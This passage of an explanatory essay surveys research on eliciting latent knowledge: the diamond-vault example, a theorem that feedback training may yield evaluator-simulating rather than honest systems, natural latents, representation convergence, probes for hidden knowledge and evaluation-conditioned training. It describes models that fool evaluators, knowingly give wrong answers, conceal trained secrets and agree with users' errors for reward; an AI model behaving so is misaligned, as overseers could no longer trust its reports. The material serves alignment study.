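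A network that adds two weighted inputs shows why the starting point matters. The input (0, 1) stands for a question about cats, and (1, 1) stands for a sequence of numbers. The teacher starts with both weights at 0, and training on the cat question changes them to (0, 0.2). Its output is now 0.2 for both the cat question and the number sequence, because both use the second weight.

A student that also starts at (0, 0) trains only on the number sequence. Its answer is 0.2 too low, so the usual rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, adds 0.1 to both weights. Its answer to the cat question rises from 0 to 0.1, halfway to the teacher's. A second student starts at (0.5, −0.1). Its answer to the number sequence is 0.4, which is 0.2 too high, so the rule subtracts 0.1 from both weights. Its answer to the cat question falls from −0.1 to −0.2, further from the teacher's. Both students now match the teacher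 better on the number sequence, but only the first has picked up some of the teacher's preference for cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a teacher that has taken one small training step. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, it will not move away from what the teacher learned. It may not move towards it either, and here it would not if the number sequence did not use the second weight. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect will be after thousands of steps, or cover a teacher that was only instructed to love cats.

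Schrodi and colleagues later found the effect in Gemma-3-4B-it, the model that learned invented words in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, however, attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small number of added ones. If this is right, the training method matters as well as the shared starting point. The LoRA explanation is hard to check for the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

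## The property itself or the describer's evidence for it

In the token examples so far, only the teacher could see the tags. Suppose the maker puts each tag where the learner can see it too. The teacher still reads the tag and says "A" or "B". If every tag in the lesson is correct, "is red" and "has an A tag" both fit all the labels. The two rules give different labels only for mistagged tokens, such as a red one with a B tag.

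A mistagged token would not help the teacher find out which rule the learner has acquired. If a learner who goes by colour called the token "A", the teacher, reading the tag, would mark this as a mistake, but would give full marks to a learner who goes by the tag. The tag is harder to deal with than an ordinary confound, such as the workshop that dyed the tokens, because the teacher has nothing to check the tag against. A teacher who suspects that the learner is going by the workshop can ask for a red token from a different workshop and use its tag to confirm the colour.

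### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem for AI systems. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. By latent knowledge they mean information that a model uses in its predictions but does not report. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond, with machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI system operates it as follows:

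1. A predictor receives the camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge which predicted videos look good, and developers train a model to predict those judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well, and carries them out.

A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake can score as well as one that keeps it safe. The video is like the tag, because it is the people's only evidence about the diamond. More cameras would help, but the system might find plans that fool those as well. However, the predictor can only predict the video correctly if its calculations somehow reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which draws on these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

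Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, such as videos of a weak AI system operating the vault in ways people can follow. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. When a plan fools people into thinking a stolen diamond is safe, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

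If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter does, because it reproduces their mistakes. If they make no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss.

### Harder questions and better simulators

An obvious remedy is to train on cases where the observer is fooled but someone else knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who tries to fool a human observer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator then supplies the correct label, which matches the translator's answer but not the answer from a simulator of this observer.

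But a simulator of a more patient observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, would also match the label. That simulator would still fail if the system used an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues then consider AI assistants that extend what people understand, and again describe a simulator of a person with that understanding. These remedies reduce the cases where the simulator goes wrong, but don't eliminate them unless people can learn everything the predictor uses.

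Training examples are also limited to things that people or nature have already produced. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a forum post, imagined showing millions of good and bad burritos to a system with superhuman engineering skill, then asking it to make one. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating machine inside would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, because none of the examples contained such a machine. The post itself raises a worry closer to the human simulator, that labels meant to pick out what is good may instead pick out "stuff that humans can be convinced is good".

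Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. One plausible failure defeats a method. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but it gives no estimate of how often the simulator would appear.

### Honest answers and true answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can observe the fact.

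In their first example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements but does not appear in the reports, so it is a latent variable for both the system and its developers. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because developers cannot directly reward an answer they cannot check.

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. If Y is the variable and o is what the system observes, the honest answer is the y that maximises

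P(Y = y | o)

under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest but untrue. So will a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and therefore ignores a correct report.

Under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones. But an evaluator has to give the reward, and evaluators accept an answer when it matches their own best guess.

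Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable when the system's best guess about the fact differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will accept. They prove that any system with the highest possible score is dishonest in this case, because it gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept instead of its own.

A learner can learn a teacher's mistakes if it can see the evidence that led to them. In the token example, the faulty printer swapped the codes on a random fifth of the tags. If the tags are hidden, the learner's best guess about what the teacher will say of a red token is "A", which is also the honest answer. The mistakes are then not learnable, and nobody who sees only the tokens could match the teacher more than 80% of the time. If the learner can see the tags, it knows that the teacher will say "B"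 of a red token with a B tag, even though it also knows the token is red. A learner that answers honestly still matches the teacher 80% of the time, but one that answers from the tags matches it every time.

So it helps to hide the describer's evidence from the learner, at least if the mistakes are random. Developers can't do this in the vault example, because the predictor's only task is to predict what the camera will show.

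### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all in training. It has three premises:

1. The developers' feedback depends on the evaluator's best guess about the answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in the training situations but would be wrong in some others.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

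Friedl and colleagues conclude that the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Their proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so a system with the second goal performs optimally there, and by the third premise training may produce it. When the evaluator is later wrong, that system gives the wrong answer even though it knows the right one. They conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

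The theorem shows that a training method is not certain to produce an honest system, but it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. The theorem would still hold if a method produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000.

The argument also depends mostly on the third premise. A method that rewards only behaviour need not be indifferent, because training doesn't pick at random among the systems that fit the data. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so a reliable theory of which systems training tends to produce could make the premise false, though correct feedback could not substitute for that theory.

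The result about learnable mistakes is more definite, but it applies to systems that earn the highest possible score, which real networks often don't. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, large models copied only some of their teachers' mistakes.

### When the variables do not match

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The token teacher meets this condition by borrowing the word "red" from other people, but a describer who has no variable for the concept does not. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to represent the world.

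In the early nineteenth century, for example, many doctors blamed cholera on foul air. Suppose one of them could ask a system that predicts outbreaks from bacteria in the drinking water how dangerous the foul air in a particular street is. If the system's model contains nothing that corresponds to this danger, it has no most probable value to report, and the definition of an honest answer does not apply. The system could instead predict what a doctor would conclude after smelling the street, but that is what the human simulator does.

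The doctor cannot ask about bacteria. They could ask about "whatever the affected streets have in common", which might refer to the bacteria, but they would not understand an answer in the system's own terms. They would do better to ask whether people who drink from a certain pump will fall ill, since the doctor and the system both have variables for drinking and illness. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on plain questions like this. Someone who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

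Even a simple question may need a complicated translation. Christiano and colleagues mention a system that represents the world in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, and one that predicts events from principles about society that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a model's calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. At the time, they were unsure whether mismatches of all kinds made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

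### Which rule training favours

One reply is that training may favour the property over the evidence for it. The small network that learned from redness and brightness can show how which one it favours depends on something other than the labels. Suppose its second input is now the tag, positive for "A" and negative for "B". It trains for one step, by the same rule as before, on a red token with an A tag and a green token with a B tag. The table shows how the network then responds to a red token with a B tag.

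| Size of the redness input | Size of the tag input | Weights after training | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 5% |

All three networks received the same labels and sort both training tokens correctly, but they differ in how strongly they represented each property beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that this also matters in large models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which networks learned simpler functions first. It also cites an experiment by Burns and colleagues, who gave the stronger model extra practice with unlabelled material from the task before it saw its teacher's labels. This reliably improved its accuracy, which suggests that a learner is more likely to select a concept it already represents prominently. But a tag with a large letter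 may be more prominent than a colour, so a preference for what is simple or prominent could favour either rule.

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, which would favour the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. The translator then only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor's calculations, while the simulator needs an entire model of how people reason. But they argue that the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator stays the same length. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 lines of code, and the translator takes 500 for each level of description between the predictor's concepts and ours. The translator would take 2,000 lines for a predictor four levels away and 12,500 for one twenty-five levels away, which is longer than the simulator.

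They admit that the physical world has only so many levels like this. They are more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But a model trained on a lot of human writing has already learned much about what people conclude from what they see, so a simulator could reuse that learning too.

### Whether different minds form the same concepts

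A translation would be easier to find if people and AI systems tended to form the same concepts. Quine's "gavagai" example illustrates how two parties can agree about every observation and still divide up the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one party's concepts are nevertheless guaranteed to be recoverable from the other's.

Suppose someone snaps every token in half. Each half shows the token's colour and has its own random scratches. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the halves but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice uses colour, which meets two conditions:

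- Redundancy: she can tell the token's colour from either half alone.
- Mediation: once she knows the colour, seeing one half tells her nothing more about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another example, because any sizeable part of the gas has the same temperature, and the parts are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. The halves always match in colour, so whatever Bob uses to account for everything they have in common must include the colour.

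They also prove that nothing weaker gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose her variable is the colour and the number of scratches on the left half. This still meets the mediation condition, but nobody can determine it from the right half. If Bob uses colour alone, nobody can work out Alice's variable from his.

The theorem holds approximately when its two conditions do, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations. The colour-blind teacher cannot predict the colour of one half from the other, so the theorem gives no guarantee about redness for a teacher and learner like these. The theorem is more useful for the vault. If "the diamond" is a natural latent of things that people and the predictor both observe, then the predictor's variables determine where the diamond is, and a direct translator exists. Training might still produce the simulator instead. A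 system that predicts the shared observations much better than people do would also break the assumption of agreement.

Other researchers look for shared concepts in real networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow, whether they train on pictures or text. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, they used a vision network to find the ten nearest pictures and a language model to find the ten nearest captions, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

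*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with far more pictures. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision network's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same model of car.

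When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed about the same at every collection size. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. One of their measures fits their conclusion less well. Within a category, agreement across the two kinds was 77–85% as strong as agreement between vision networks, but over the whole collection it was only 51–58% as strong.

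Agreement is also hard to measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher scores by chance, partly because researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other (900 comparisons if each has 30 layers) and report the best match. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing the scores with the pairs shuffled, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement on which items were neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse test. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, by one measure, language models were more similar before any training (0.864) than after it (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the way engineers build them.

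A describer may therefore count on an AI system having something like "diamond" or "room". The evidence for shared concepts is much weaker for fine distinctions, including those the describer has trouble perceiving or putting into words.

### Reading the internal state

If feedback on answers can't distinguish the translator from the simulator, developers could try to look inside the model. A probe is a simple function, often linear, that researchers fit to predict some fact from a model's internal state. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could use probes to predict whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading.

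In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues built an early test of this for latent knowledge. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in a question and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared. Probes fitted to the models' internal states on Alice's questions could often recover the correct answers to Bob's, so the models had kept that information even while giving wrong answers.

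Newer tests use models that conceal something. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses models trained to act on a fact while denying that they know it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that censorship has made evasive. For one of its training sets, the researchers had a model rewrite deceptive replies as honest ones, which it could do because it also received the instructions that had told the model that wrote the deceptive replies to deceive.

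Researchers in such experiments know, or can look up, what the model is hiding, so they can check whether a method has found it. The token teacher has no such check. A probe is also a learner, and if the teacher fits one using labels from the tags, a direction that represents the tag will fit as well as one that represents redness. Probes have an advantage over feedback on answers because they can use only the information in the internal state at the layer where researchers attach them. If an early layer represented colour but did not yet carry information about the tag, a probe there could find only colour, but someone would have to know that the layer was like this.

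### Telling the learner how good the feedback is

Harris and colleagues propose keeping the flawed feedback and telling the model about the flaws. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example comes with a description of whoever is judging the answer. When people later use the model, they describe a better judge than any described in training. Similarly, the token teacher could tell the learner whether each batch came from a careless or careful printer, then ask how a judge who can see the tokens' colours would sort them.

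In one experiment, Harris and colleagues had a model decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Each problem came with a number, s, for how easily the user could sway the judge. The model earned s points for accepting a wrong answer and 1 point for rejecting it, so when s was 1.2, for example, it scored higher by agreeing with the user's mistake. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. They then told the model that the judge could not be swayed at all.

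| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 51.5% |
| Descriptions matched to the wrong examples | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% |

The results behind this average varied considerably between training runs. The learner learned to use correct descriptions in six of the nine runs that provided them.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Another model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, although it refused to answer more often. The labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles. The ratings are uncertain because the model that gave them was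 closely related to the one that wrote the training articles.

Both experiments used concepts that the models very probably had already, since a modern language model can add single digits and has been trained on many articles described as unbiased. The describer also knew what was wrong with the feedback and could put it into words. A describer who doesn't know that the tags are wrong about dark red tokens cannot mention the error. They can still ask for the verdict a perfect judge would give, but the learner has to work out whether "perfect judge" means one who sees the colour of every token or, for example, one who never misreads a tag.
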